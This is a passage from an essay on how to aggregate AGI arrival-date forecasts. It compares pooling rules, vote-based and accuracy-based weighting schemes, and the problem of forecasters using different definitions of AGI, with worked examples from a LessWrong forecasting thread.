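Under-confidence is a fault, but the disagreement that causes it also makes the pool more accurate. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows how the two are connected for a large family of scoring rules. One of them, the continuous ranked probability score, suits timelines. It compares a forecaster's curve with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 on the date T when the event happens:

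score = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ T})² dt

The expression in braces is 0 before T and 1 afterwards. The score is in years, and lower is better. If AGI arrived in 2050, adding up the squared gaps from 2020 to 2100 would give A a score of 10.1 years, B 6.8 and C 28.2, an average of 15.0. The linear pool would score 10.9, which is worse than A and B but 4.1 years better than the average.

Those 4.1 years would be the same for any other arrival date. In Krüger's result, the pool's score is always the members' average score minus a term D, which measures their disagreement:

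D = Σ wᵢ ∫ (Fᵢ(t) − F(t))² dt

Someone who does not know which forecaster to trust therefore does better, on this score, by using the pool than by picking a member at random according to the weights. The pool will not necessarily beat the best member.

The same average disagreement, D, explains the pool's under-confidence. Any distribution implies an expected score, which is the score it should get on average if it is right. The linear pool's expected score is the average of the members' expected scores plus D, while its actual score is the average of their actual scores minus D. If the members on average get the scores they expect, the pool's actual score is better than its expected score by 2D. So the more a group of well-calibrated forecasters disagree, the more their pool improves on their average score and the more under-confident it is.

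Krüger also proves that, by this measure, the linear pool has the smallest average distance to its members of all possible combinations. This supports using it to represent what a group thinks, but gives weaker support for using it to predict, since a fair summary of several people's opinions can still leave out what they would conclude together.

### Averaging the dates instead

Statisticians concerned that pooled distributions are too wide have often used quantile averaging. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) compared it with the linear pool, weighting forecasters equally in both. The two methods give the same mean, but quantile averaging always gives a lower variance. Quantile averaging also predicted better on economic growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, both when the linear pool was over-confident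 and when it was under-confident.

Quantile averaging is not fully calibrated either. Krüger shows that when the members' own expected scores are accurate, the quantile average is still under-confident, though it implies less uncertainty than the linear pool. The median curve is also under-confident, but less so than the linear pool. According to *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, it is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that decades of comparisons have not settled whether the mean or the median is better for single-number forecasts.

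Other evidence counts against averaging quantiles. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examines 49 studies in which experts gave probability distributions for quantities in their own fields. In 28 of them, a standard test would reject the hypothesis that the quantile average was statistically accurate. In their review of this work, Taylor and Meng say that averaging probabilities was noticeably more accurate than averaging dates or other quantiles. In electricity forecasting, studies disagree on which method is better.

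Taylor and Meng propose a compromise, which they call angular combining. When all the cumulative curves are on one graph, the linear pool averages them vertically and quantile averaging averages them horizontally. Taylor and Meng instead draw a line that slopes downwards from left to right, find the point where it crosses each curve, and average both the dates and the probabilities of those points. Moving the line across the graph traces out the combined curve. A line at 0 degrees gives quantile averaging, and one at 90 degrees gives the linear pool. When they combine their pair of bell curves, the result has a single peak until the angle exceeds about 85 degrees.

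A slanted line has a practical advantage for timelines, because it can cross a curve that never reaches 50%. In the example, the line is at 45 degrees on a graph where the 80 years from 2020 to 2100 are drawn as long as the scale from 0 to 100%. One such line crosses A's curve at 69% in late 2043, B's at 55% in late 2054 and C's at 26% in mid-2077. The average of these points is 50% in 2058.7, so this method gives a median where quantile averaging gives none. But the result changes with the angle and with the scale of the graph. Taylor and Meng recommend choosing the angle that would have worked best on past data, but there are no such data for AGI.

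### When the forecasters are over-confident

The argument against the linear pool assumes that the individual forecasts are calibrated. People often give ranges that are too narrow, so the width that pooling adds can be an advantage. Gneiting and Ranjan themselves think this helps explain why linear pooling succeeds so often in practice. Irpan's 2015 forecast, which put 40% on a single five-year period, was plausibly overconfident.

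How much the width helps depends on whether people make the same mistakes. The table below covers four cases, each with three forecasters who give bell-shaped timelines and no chance that AGI never arrives. Their central dates typically miss the truth by 15 years. In two cases, the forecasters know this and give distributions with a standard deviation of 15 years. In the other two, they are over-confident and give 5 years. The last two columns show the width of the combined distribution, calculated from the variance formula above and the average disagreement expected in each case.

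| Correlation of errors | Each forecaster's stated spread | Typical error of the combined central date | Spread under quantile averaging | Spread under the linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 8.7 years | 15 years | 19.4 years |
| None | 5 years | 8.7 years | 5 years | 13.2 years |
| 0.5 | 15 years | 12.2 years | 15 years | 17.3 years |
| 0.5 | 5 years | 12.2 years | 5 years | 10.0 years |

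If the forecasters are calibrated, both methods produce distributions that are too wide, and the linear pool's is the wider one. If they are over-confident and their errors are independent, quantile averaging keeps their over-confidence, while the linear pool overcorrects and is too wide. In the last row, the forecasters are over-confident and also tend to be wrong in the same direction. Even the linear pool is too narrow in this case, because it adds width only to the extent that the forecasts disagree.

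AGI forecasters plausibly belong near the last row, because they share so much of their evidence. That favours the linear pool over quantile averaging, but it also means a pooled curve that looks very wide may still be too narrow. This placement is a judgement, because nobody can measure how correlated people's errors are about an event that has not happened.

### Which rules organisers have used

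The LessWrong organisers used a linear pool weighted by votes, and AI Impacts uses one to combine its respondents' fitted curves. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, mainly reported each group's median answer. For a question about a fixed year, this median is one point on the median curve, so a minority with very early timelines has little influence on it.

Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters that formed around forecasting competitions, combined its forecasts using the geometric mean of odds. It first removed the highest and the lowest forecast, which protects the result from one person's near-zero probability. The aggregate was a 32% chance of AGI within twenty years.

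In its update four months later, Samotsvety (2023) published the results of several rules side by side for nine forecasts:

| Rule | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 31% | 63% | 81% |
| Geometric mean of the probabilities | 30% | 62% | 80% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 30% | 63% | 82% |

The choice of rule hardly matters here because the forecasters largely agreed. Their probabilities for 2050 had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, compared with 32 for A, B and C. The group also averaged its members' dates, which is quantile averaging, and got 2026 for a 10% chance, 2041 for 50% and 2164 for 90%. The 2164 average is fragile because the individual dates for 90% had a standard deviation of about 80 years.

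Atkinson then recombined Samotsvety's forecasts using the same rule, the geometric mean of odds, but first fitted a gamma curve to each forecast. The median was 2043, close to the group's own figure, but the 90% date moved from 2164 to 2104 and the probability of AGI by 2100 rose from 82% to 89%. In this case, fitting a full curve to a few stated numbers made far more difference than the choice between a mean and a geometric mean.

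Epoch AI's literature review combined the published models using a weighted linear average, which gave a median of 2089, and the judgement-based forecasts using a weighted geometric mean of odds, which gave 2045. The gap comes mainly from the inputs, since the models gave early arrival much lower probabilities. Using a weighted linear average for the judgement-based forecasts as well leaves their combined probability of arrival by 2050 at 57% and lowers the probability by 2100 from 88% to 85%. The linear average suits the models in one respect, because Epoch's staff weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions were to be essentially accurate, which is close to the situation in which a linear average is exactly right.

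## Weighting forecasters by votes and by other signals

The examples so far gave A, B and C equal weights. The LessWrong organisers weighted each forecast by its comment's share of the votes. If forecaster i's comment has vᵢ votes, then

wᵢ = vᵢ / Σvⱼ

Suppose A's comment got 20 votes, B's 10 and C's 5. Their weights are then 57%, 29% and 14%, and the median of the linear pool moves from 2057 to about 2043. If A had got 5 votes and C 20, the median would have moved to 2080.

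| Votes for A, B and C | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 17.3% | 45.7% | 70.0% | 2057.2 |
| 20, 10, 5 | 26.0% | 58.9% | 78.6% | 2042.8 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 9.7% | 31.9% | 59.3% | 2080.4 |

With equal weights, switching from the linear pool to the geometric mean of odds changed the median by only two years.

Unequal weights also make the crowd smaller in effect. If forecasters err independently and by the same typical amount σ, the weighted average of their central dates has an error variance of σ²Σwᵢ². An equally weighted average of n forecasters has a variance of σ²/n. The effective number of forecasters is the n that makes the two equal:

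effective number = 1/Σwᵢ²

The effective number of forecasters for A, B and C is 1/(0.327 + 0.082 + 0.020), or about 2.3. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, three equally weighted forecasters count as only 1.5 independent ones, and weighting by votes reduces that to 1.4. Concentrating the weight therefore lowers the effective number only slightly when forecasters make similar mistakes.

A smaller crowd is worth using if its members are more accurate. If forecasters' errors are independent, the best weight for each forecaster is inversely proportional to their error variance. Weights of 20, 10 and 5 votes are therefore about right if C's typical error is twice A's. The table gives the typical error of the combined central date in that case and in two others.

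| Typical errors of A, B and C | Equal weights | Weights from 20, 10 and 5 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 14 and 20 years | 8.8 years | 7.5 years |
| 14, 14 and 14 years | 8.1 years | 9.2 years |
| 20, 14 and 10 years | 8.8 years | 12.2 years |

Votes that track accuracy almost perfectly improve the result by 1.3 years. Votes unrelated to accuracy make it worse by 1.1 years, and votes that favour the worst forecaster make it worse by 3.4 years. An organiser who uses votes therefore needs some reason to think they go to the better forecasters.

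### What a LessWrong vote expressed

LessWrong advised users to upvote what they wanted to see more of, which could be a good argument, an unusual view or a joke. The thread's organisers had invited people to post curves they disagreed with, and a reader could upvote such a comment without believing the curve. Votes also stayed with a comment when its forecast changed. Perez tripled his probability for "after 2100" after receiving feedback, and any votes he already had counted towards the new curve.

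Many votes expressed agreement. When LessWrong later added a separate vote for agreement, one user who disliked the change said their votes had roughly reflected how glad they were that someone had written a comment, multiplied by how much they agreed with it.

Some LessWrong users voted to move a post's score towards a target. *Do you vote based on what you think total karma should be*, a LessWrong discussion with a poll, began with a user who had strongly downvoted a post they would have upvoted if its score had been lower. LessWrong calls these scores "karma", and uses the same word for the total a user has earned. One reply defended the habit: if everyone votes towards a target, the score settles near the median of their targets, whereas independent votes accumulate on anything slightly good that many people see. Another objected that the result then depends on the order in which people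 vote. A third described the ordinary system as "karma = appeal × visibility".

Weighting forecasts by votes has a serious problem, because vote counts depend on how many people see a comment. Suppose 100 people read A's comment and 20% upvote it, while B posts late and 25 people read B's comment, of whom 40% upvote it. A gets 20 votes and B gets 10, so B's forecast has half the weight of A's even though B's readers were twice as likely to upvote.

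The author's standing may also have affected a comment's score, although by 2020 the site had reduced one source of this effect. Comments had once started with a strong upvote from their own author, and a user complained that a typical score therefore depended more on who had posted the comment than on what anyone else thought of it. *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) announced that comments would start with a normal upvote instead.

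Votes still count for more when they come from users with more karma. According to a LessWrong help page by jimrandomh and others, a normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from a user with at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote, cast with a longer click, is worth 1 point from a new user, 6 from someone with 1,000 karma, 10 from someone with 25,000 and at most 16. These are the current values. Strong votes were introduced in 2018, and normal votes have been worth 1 or 2 points since February 2020.

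On this scale, one strong upvote from a user with 25,000 karma would raise C's comment from 5 points to 15 and move the pool's median from 2043 to 2053. This assumes that the weights come from points. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* describes them as "the number of votes" each comment received, which could also mean the count of votes cast that LessWrong displays when a reader hovers over the score. If the organisers used that count, a strong vote counted the same as an ordinary one, and a downvote would have increased a forecast's weight.

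By June 2022, LessWrong had given comments a second vote, for agreement, which affects neither the comment's position on the page nor its author's karma. *"Two-factor" voting ("two dimensional": karma, agreement) for EA forum?* (david_reinstein, 2022) proposed the same for the EA Forum, a related site for the effective altruism movement, so that people could value a contribution without endorsing its claim. An organiser repeating the 2020 exercise could now weight forecasts by karma alone. Those weights would be closer to a judgement of quality if people vote differently on the two scales, but one LessWrong user expected karma and agreement to go together in most cases.

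### The case for votes, and the case against

Voting requires no extra work from the organisers, and voters have had a chance to read the reasons as well as look at the curve. They can tell a quick sketch from a carefully considered forecast better than a formula can, and they can keep a careless or joking answer from getting much weight without an organiser having to decide whom to exclude. Defenders of karma-dependent voting add that long-standing users tend to have better judgement and are less likely to be trolls or duplicate accounts.

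Votes can also make the crowd larger. If 35 readers each vote only for the curve nearest their own forecast, the weighted pool of A, B and C approximates the average opinion of those readers. Such a poll of the site's readers may be useful, but it doesn't weight forecasts by expertise.

In practice people can upvote as many comments as they like, so popular opinions count twice. Suppose eight of fourteen forecasters expect AGI early and six expect it late. Readers are split in the same proportion, and each upvotes every forecast on their own side. An early forecast then gets eight votes for every six that a late one gets. The early side's share of the weight is

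(8 × 8)/(8 × 8 + 6 × 6) = 64%

although only 57% of the forecasters, and 57% of the readers, belong to it. The majority gets extra weight once for having more forecasts in the pool and again for having more readers to vote for each of them.

Karma-dependent voting can reinforce this. People earn karma when others upvote their writing, so those whose views have been popular get stronger votes on everyone else's. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that concentrated karma makes groupthink worse on the EA Forum, which uses a similar scale. Its author had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts but already had a strong vote worth 5 points. It adds that one or two strong votes stand out more on comments, as the forecasts in the LessWrong thread were, because comments attract less interest than top-level posts.

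### How much an early vote can matter

Early votes also influence later ones. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a randomised experiment that measured this effect on a news-aggregation site. The site was similar to Reddit, and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months (MIT News, *How online ratings affect your judgment*). The researchers randomly changed the ratings of some comments, for example by upvoting them just after they were posted, and compared what happened next with a control group. Random assignment allowed them to separate the effect of an early vote from the quality of the comment.

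The artificial upvote made later readers 32% more likely to rate the comment positively and raised the final rating by 25% on average. An artificial downvote had no comparable lasting effect, because other users corrected it. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes this as path dependence, meaning that what people see first affects how they rate, and their ratings affect the people after them.

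A 25% increase distorts the aggregate only modestly. If A's 20 votes became 25, the pool's median would move from late 2042 to late 2040. If C's 5 became 6.25, the median would move to 2044. One strong vote from a well-established user distorts the aggregate more, as does the decision to use votes at all. LessWrong may also have had less herding than the site in the experiment, since users who vote to bring a score to a target hold back when it is already high. *Meta*, a LessWrong post, warned readers that the result applied to their own site, though its author thought they used karma well on the whole.

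The experiment studied ratings of comments, and neither it nor the LessWrong discussions compared votes with accuracy. The organiser could test whether higher-voted forecasts score better by collecting threads of forecasts whose outcomes are now known, with votes recorded before those outcomes. Without such a test, the case for vote weights rests on the plausible idea that readers recognise good judgement.

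### Equal weights, and more weight for newer forecasts

Equal weights are the obvious alternative and have a surprisingly good record. Wang and colleagues describe a "forecast combination puzzle", in which simple averages often beat sophisticated weights that should in theory be better. In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, an equally weighted combination came third on yearly data. In a separate comparison of growth and unemployment forecasts, few weighting schemes beat the simple average.

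The usual explanation is that the best weights depend on numbers nobody knows. Minimising the error variance of a pooled point forecast requires every forecaster's error variance and the covariance of every pair, which for fourteen forecasters means 14 variances and 91 covariances. Estimating these 105 numbers from a short record can add more error than the weighting removes, and for AGI there is no record at all. Equal weights need no data, but the organiser must still decide whether a near-copy of somebody else's curve counts as a separate forecast.

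Metaculus instead weights its members by how recently they forecast. Under its published rule, it keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. On date questions, it then combines the distributions in a linear pool with those weights. With fourteen forecasters, the newest would get 17% of the weight and the oldest 1%, and the effective number of forecasters would be 9.6.

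This rule needs only the time of each forecast, so it works for AGI. It also corrects a fault of the LessWrong aggregate, in which forecasts keep their weight even when they are out of date. But Metaculus's rule favours people who post late, and recent forecasts aren't always better informed. If A posted first and C last, the median would be about 2069, and if C posted first and A last, it would be in 2047. Votes, by contrast, tend to favour people who post early.

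### Weights from past accuracy

Roger Cooke's "classical model", a standard method in risk analysis, weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, an expert usually gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If the expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true values fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the 95th. The analyst calculates the probability that a calibrated expert's results would differ from these percentages by at least as much as the observed results do. The expert's weight is this probability multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, and the analyst can exclude anyone whose calibration is too poor.

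The method weights experts very unequally. Suppose that on ten seed questions, the true values fall in one expert's four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, and in a second, over-confident expert's intervals 3, 2, 2 and 3 times. The usual chi-squared approximation gives calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.0018, so the first expert gets over 400 times the weight of the second, unless the second's narrower ranges make up some of the difference.

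Budescu and Chen's contribution weights measure how much worse the crowd would have done without each forecaster. For every past question, the analyst scores the pool with and without that person, averages the differences, and gives weight only to people who improved the pool. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI had arrived in 2050. The equally weighted pool of A, B and C would then score 10.9 years on the measure used earlier, where lower is better.

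| Forecaster | Own score | Pool's score without them | Contribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.1 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 57% |
| B | 6.8 | 13.6 | 2.7 | 43% |
| C | 28.2 | 7.7 | −3.2 | 0% |

A gets more weight than B, despite making a worse forecast, because A's early dates offset C's late ones. Weighting forecasters by what they add to the pool guards against the duplication that vote weights encourage, since even an accurate forecaster adds little by repeating others.

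Both methods need questions that have already resolved, which the AGI question has not, and Budescu and Chen's needs the same people to have answered many of them. An organiser could use questions about benchmark scores or release dates, which resolve within months, though skill at those may not carry over to forecasting a date decades away. The LessWrong participants had not answered a common set of such questions.

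Giving more weight to forecasters with better records may improve a large crowd's forecast only slightly, even when the records are long. Metaculus computed an aggregate weighted this way alongside its ordinary one. In 2022 a member of Samotsvety compared the two as they stood when yes-or-no questions resolved. The weighted aggregate had a logarithmic score of 0.438 and the ordinary one 0.426, where higher is better. For questions with numerical answers, the scores were 2.19 and 2.12.

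### Surprisingly popular answers

Drazen Prelec and colleagues found a way to identify informed people without any past record. Their method asks everyone for their answer and for how many others they think will give each answer. It then picks the answer that is more popular than the group predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say "yes" and expect most others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to say "yes". "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, and the method picks it even if a majority says "yes".

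A survey could collect such answers about AGI straight away, for example by asking whether AGI will arrive by 2040 and what share of respondents will say yes. If 35% say yes but the average prediction was 25%, the method's answer is "yes", even though 65% said no. Asking the same questions about several other years would produce a rough timeline, although each answer would be a yes or a no instead of a probability.

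The method assumes that some respondents have better evidence and know that others lack it. But people with unusual timelines often know that theirs are unusual, whether or not they have better evidence. Kokotajlo, for example, wrote in the thread that he knew his timelines were shorter than most. A group of mistaken people who knew they were in the minority would therefore look much like a group of experts. Predictions of others' answers would also be nearly useless in an open thread, where anyone could look those answers up first.

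### Choosing who is in the pool

Leaving a forecaster out gives them a weight of zero, so an organiser who weights all participants equally has still made a decision about weights. In 2022, Samotsvety's eleven forecasters together gave a 32% chance of AGI within twenty years and a 73% chance by 2100. To reduce concerns about in-group bias, the group also published an aggregate for the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined, which gave 26% and 77%. Using only these five therefore moved probability from the next two decades to later ones.

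After removing the highest and lowest forecasts, the 26% comes from only three forecasts, each with a third of the weight, and the 32% comes from nine. The eleven individual probabilities ranged from 10% to 70%, and with so few people, replacing one forecaster could plausibly account for a good part of the gap.

The forecasters in the LessWrong thread were self-selected. They had come across the thread, had some view about AGI and were willing to attach their names or pseudonyms to a curve. Readers who thought the question was meaningless could say so in a comment but could not enter that view into Elicit. Weighting by votes cannot correct for the absence of people who never posted.

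Some people write their weights down. One EA Forum author spent about 40 hours on a personal forecast of transformative AI and gave these weights to the sources for its "outside view", the part based on other people's forecasts:

| Source | Weight |
|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's model of the computing power AI needs | 20% |
| Tom Davidson's model based on the history of similar problems, with his own numbers | 20% |
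| The author's version of Davidson's model | 30% |
| AI Impacts' 2016 surveys | 10% |
| Kokotajlo's forecast from the LessWrong thread | 7% |
| Another person with very short timelines | 3% |
| Sempere's forecast from the thread, with its probabilities halved | 10% |

The author guessed that Sempere saw a 50% chance of AGI leading to transformative AI, and so halved Sempere's AGI probabilities to get a forecast of transformative AI. The outside view made up 80% of the final forecast, so Kokotajlo's curve had a final weight of 5.6%, and the surveys, with hundreds of respondents, had 8%. For half of the outside view, the author pushed the dates back by seven years to correct for possible biases.

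The seven weights give an effective number of 5.1 sources, but two of the sources are versions of Davidson's model, and counting them as one reduces the number to 3.2. The author said the result was especially sensitive to which forecasts went into the outside view and how much weight each got. A commenter objected to giving equal shares to people with short and long timelines, because this suggested that the author had included whatever forecasts were around without judging how well each person reasoned. The commenter would have preferred an explicit statement that two people seemed well informed and that neither was clearly the better reasoner. Still, readers could see these weights and dispute them, which is harder with a score that adds up hundreds of unexplained votes.

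## When forecasters answer different questions

Every combining rule and weighting scheme described so far assumes that the curves are forecasts of the same event, but in the LessWrong thread they were not. The organisers asked for a "timeline until human-level AGI" and let each participant decide what that meant. Two participants with medians of 2034 and 2079 might have disagreed about the future of AI, or they might have been forecasting different kinds of AI.

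### What the participants meant by AGI

At least seven participants indicated what they were forecasting.

| Forecaster | What counted as AGI | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ethan Perez | A single model that can "see, talk, act, and reason", after a Metaculus question | 25% from existing techniques by 2037; 15% after 2100 |
| datscilly | Passing a set of tests from two Metaculus questions, including a Turing test | 50% chance of 2028 to 2045 if current methods scale; much later on the rule of thumb |
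| Sammy Martin | An agent that can plan towards a goal and carry the plan out | 5% before 2030 |
| Tim Dettmers | Human-level intelligence that makes no "silly" mistakes | 2035 to 2037, or never |
| Rohin Shah | Transformative AI | Median of about 2045, in a later update |
| A participant with long timelines | The first year of radical economic, technological or scientific progress | 5% by 2029, 25% by 2049, median 2079 |
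| Another, with longer ones | AI better at any task than any human living in 2020 | 22% before 2100, 26% after, 52% never |

Some of these are facts about a machine, such as its test results or its ability to plan, and others are facts about the world after the machine exists. The same future can satisfy one definition but not another. Martin counted a world where separate AI services can do most economically useful tasks, but no single system is broadly competent, as one where AGI is never developed. He also thought that a language model with human-level command of language would be "very transformative" without being AGI. Under Shah's definition, the same model could count as AGI. If both men thought this future likely, Shah would put more probability on the early years of his curve, and Martin would put more in his open tail.

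The bet that a commenter proposed between Daniel Kokotajlo and Martin, who posts as SDM, has the same problem. Martin was willing to take it. Kokotajlo had explained his forecast in terms of transformative AI, so if language models had transformed the economy by 2029 without planning anything, both could have claimed to have won, Kokotajlo his $78 and Martin his $22. Kokotajlo hesitated for a different reason. He expected that if he won, he would either be dead or have much less need for money.

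Several participants, including Ben Pace, gave a curve and their reasons but no definition of AGI, so readers can only guess which row of the table those forecasts belong in.

### One forecaster, two definitions

The people in the table have different beliefs about AI as well as different definitions of AGI, so the table can't show how much the definitions matter. Dettmers gives better evidence because he considered two definitions at the same time, with the same beliefs about hardware. If AGI must not make silly mistakes, he expected it from quantum computers between 2035 and 2037, or not at all. If it may make stupid mistakes and only has to solve problems better than humans on average, he said he would be "pretty much in line" with Perez, who gave AGI an 85% chance of arriving before 2100.

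His argument explains why the difference is so large. He thought that the size of atoms, the heat that chips give off and the speed of light would limit further growth in computing capability to about a hundredfold, and that neural networks that scale better might bring a further ten- to hundredfold gain. Those gains are presumably enough for the looser kind of AGI but not for the stricter kind, so a modest change in the definition turned a likely event into one that might never happen. By 2020 he had held this view of the hardware for five years, and *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) still argues from the physical reality of computation, which he thinks most discussions of AGI leave out.

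A rough calculation shows how his choice affected the aggregate. The thread does not give his probability for the quantum route, so suppose it was 20%, and suppose his forecast had one fourteenth of the weight. His strict curve then stands at 20% in mid-2047, while Perez's distribution, computed from his description, stands at 45%. Replacing the strict curve with the loose one, which changes his reading of "AGI" but not his beliefs about computers, would raise the pool by 25/14, or 1.8 percentage points, in that year. Since the pool rises by about 1.7 points a year just before its median, the median would move about one year earlier. The open tail, which holds a fifth of the pool's probability, would change more, losing 65/14, or 4.6 points, almost a quarter of its total.

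Some participants changed their definition when they revised their forecast, which makes the revision harder to interpret. The participant who moved from 2079 to about 2060 had found a definition of AGI they were happy with, which they judged roughly as hard to satisfy as transformative AI, perhaps slightly easier. They also gave reasons unrelated to the definition, including the possibility that spending on AI would pass 1% of GDP, so the new definition probably explains only a small part of the nineteen-year shift.

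The participant who put 52% on "never" discovered a more important ambiguity when they noticed that they expected AI to beat humans at any *game* much sooner than at any *task*. They reasoned that a game is a task that somebody has fully specified. An AI might fail to clean a flat acceptably because nobody can spell out what "don't cause any harm in the process" means, even if the cleaning itself is easy for it. They concluded that they had been forecasting when AI would be both capable and aligned, meaning that it does what people want. When asked again about AI that is better and cheaper at any well-defined task, they answered "maybe 2080". Their original forecast had no median because more than half its probability was on "never".

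### What the pool computes

Suppose an organiser sorts the forecasters by definition. Let W_d be the total weight of the people who used definition d, and let F_d be the linear pool of their curves alone. The overall linear pool is then

F(t) = Σ W_d F_d(t)

This is the same number as before, since sorting the terms of a sum does not change it. But the sorting shows that the weights apply to definitions as well as forecasters. A reader who upvoted Dettmers for his argument about chips also gave more weight to the definition that rules out silly mistakes, whether or not the reader liked that definition. If the invented forecasters A, B and C had each dated a different event, the votes in the earlier example would have been votes between events, and the 37-year shift in the median from reversing the votes would measure the readers' preferences among definitions.

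The pool of mixed definitions does have an exact meaning, though hardly one that a reader would guess. Let T_d be the date on which definition d is satisfied, and let S(t) be the share of the total weight whose event has happened by t:

S(t) = Σ W_d × 1{T_d ≤ t}

If every F_d is the right probability for its event, F(t) is the expected value of S(t), however the events depend on one another. Suppose A is forecasting when AI will pass a set of tests, B when AI could do any remote job, and C when the economy will be transformed. With equal weights, their pooled forecast for 2050 is 45.7%. The share S(t) can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on how many of the three events have happened. If they happen in that order, these values have probabilities of 25%, 25%, 38% and 12%, so the expected share is 45.7%. Reading this figure as "a 46% chance of AGI by 2050" mistakes the expected share of three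 events for the probability of a single event.

No single event can settle a forecast that pools answers to different questions. Suppose AI passes the tests in 2030, works as a planning agent in 2040 and transforms the economy in 2060. The thread's median of 2047 would then be seventeen years too late for the first event, seven years too late for the second and thirteen years too early for the third.

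The best argument for the linear pool treats each weight as the probability that this forecaster has the correct curve. It fails here because the forecasters are predicting different events, so all of their curves could be correct. One could rescue the argument by treating W_d as the probability that definition d is what "AGI" really means, or what people will eventually agree to call AGI, but the people who voted on comments in August 2020 weren't estimating that probability.

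### Disagreement about the world, or about the word

A's curve is never below B's, and B's is never below C's. All three curves could come from one person with a single view of the future who is dating three successively harder events, so a reader who assumes that A is an optimist about the speed of progress and C a sceptic may be wrong.

This second reading is always possible for curves in this order. Suppose the pace of progress depends on one unknown number u, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with low values meaning fast progress. Suppose also that each event happens on the date when its curve reaches u, or never if the curve doesn't get that high. Each event then has exactly the probabilities in its curve. Because A's curve is never below B's, it reaches u no later than B's does, so A's event never comes after B's.

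| Value of u | A's event | B's event | C's event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2022 | 2030 | 2047 |
| 0.3 | 2027 | 2040 | 2083 |
| 0.5 | 2034 | 2050 | After 2100 or never |

Each row describes a coherent sequence in which AI first passes the tests, later becomes able to do the jobs, and finally transforms the economy, if it ever does.

The pool is identical under both readings, so no further analysis of the same data can show which reading is right. Statisticians call this an identification problem. If A, B and C disagree about one event, at least two of them have a poor curve, evidence should draw them together over time, and the width of the pool reflects uncertainty about a date. If they are dating different events, all three can be right and evidence need never bring them together. In that case, instead of the pool's 45.7% for 2050, a planner who cares only about the tests should use 75%,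 and one who cares only about the economy should use 12%.

In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023 by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, three people forecast the year in which AI systems could replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. The median was 4 years away for Daniel Kokotajlo, 13 years for Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and 40 years for Ege Erdil of Epoch. Their medians spanned 36 years even though they shared a definition and had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question.

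Once they were all forecasting the same event, they could look for why their beliefs differed. Erdil gave a 50% chance that a model based mainly on computing power captures most of what matters. If he were sure of it, he said, he would more or less agree with Cotra. His median was later because in the other 50% he saw no clear path to AGI and defaulted to long timescales. Cotra suspected that Kokotajlo generally preferred to forecast a weaker endpoint than she did. She thought that using a common question removed most of this difference, though probably not all.

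*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives one person's estimate of the time between AI being able to handle 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI clearly outthinking the greatest human geniuses in nine fields out of ten. It gives a 25% chance that this gap will be less than one year, 50% less than four and 75% less than ten. If two people agreed with these estimates but one called the first event "AGI" and the other the second, their forecast curves would typically lie a few years apart, and both would see a 25% chance of the events being more than a decade apart.

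The order of two forecasts can sometimes show that the forecasters disagree about the world and not only about definitions. A coherent forecaster cannot expect an event sooner than another event it requires. Kokotajlo's median for transformative AI was late 2034, while Perez's median for a model that can see, talk, act and reason was 2046. If transforming the economy takes a system at least as capable as the one Perez described, the definitions should have made Kokotajlo's forecast the later one. It was more than eleven years earlier, so the two must have disagreed about the world, and by more than the gap between their medians.

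Most pairs in the thread can't be checked this way. The forecaster with the strictest definition, AI better than any human at any task, also gave the latest dates, which fits both explanations.

### Differences that a definition can leave open

Two people may agree on what AGI can do and still forecast the dates of different events. Shah chose transformative AI partly because he did not know what the organisers meant by AGI, but he found his own target "still pretty fuzzy". It could mean the date a developer finishes training the model or the date the economy visibly changes. He first leaned towards the end of training, then dropped that because many models might contribute, leaving no single training run to date. In his later update he switched to the economic effect and also moved towards shorter timelines. Since the effect cannot come before the training, his estimate for the technology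 itself must have moved earlier by more than his dates did.

There is a similar gap between what AI could do and what people use it for. The question about remote jobs concerns systems that *could* replace the workers, but employers, regulators and customers decide when the replacement happens. The participant with the 2079 median said their biggest disagreement with the rest of the thread was that they expected a great deal of work between expensive demonstrations and real economic performance. They later added delays from regulation and the difficulty of making AI reliable. These reasons would matter little to someone forecasting when a laboratory first has the system.

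*My AI Opinions* predicts that AI smarter than the greatest human geniuses will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. So a forecast of "AI does most jobs" can have a later median than a forecast of "AI surpasses everyone", even though doing most jobs requires less capable AI.

Forecasters also differ in how they treat catastrophes. The forecast with 52% on "never" attributed most of that to humanity going extinct or to somebody ending the simulation we might be living in. Only 22% was on dates before 2100. Someone who took "when will AGI arrive?" to mean "when, assuming it does?" would drop the 52% and divide the rest by 0.48:

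0.22/0.48 = 46% before 2100, and 0.26/0.48 = 54% after

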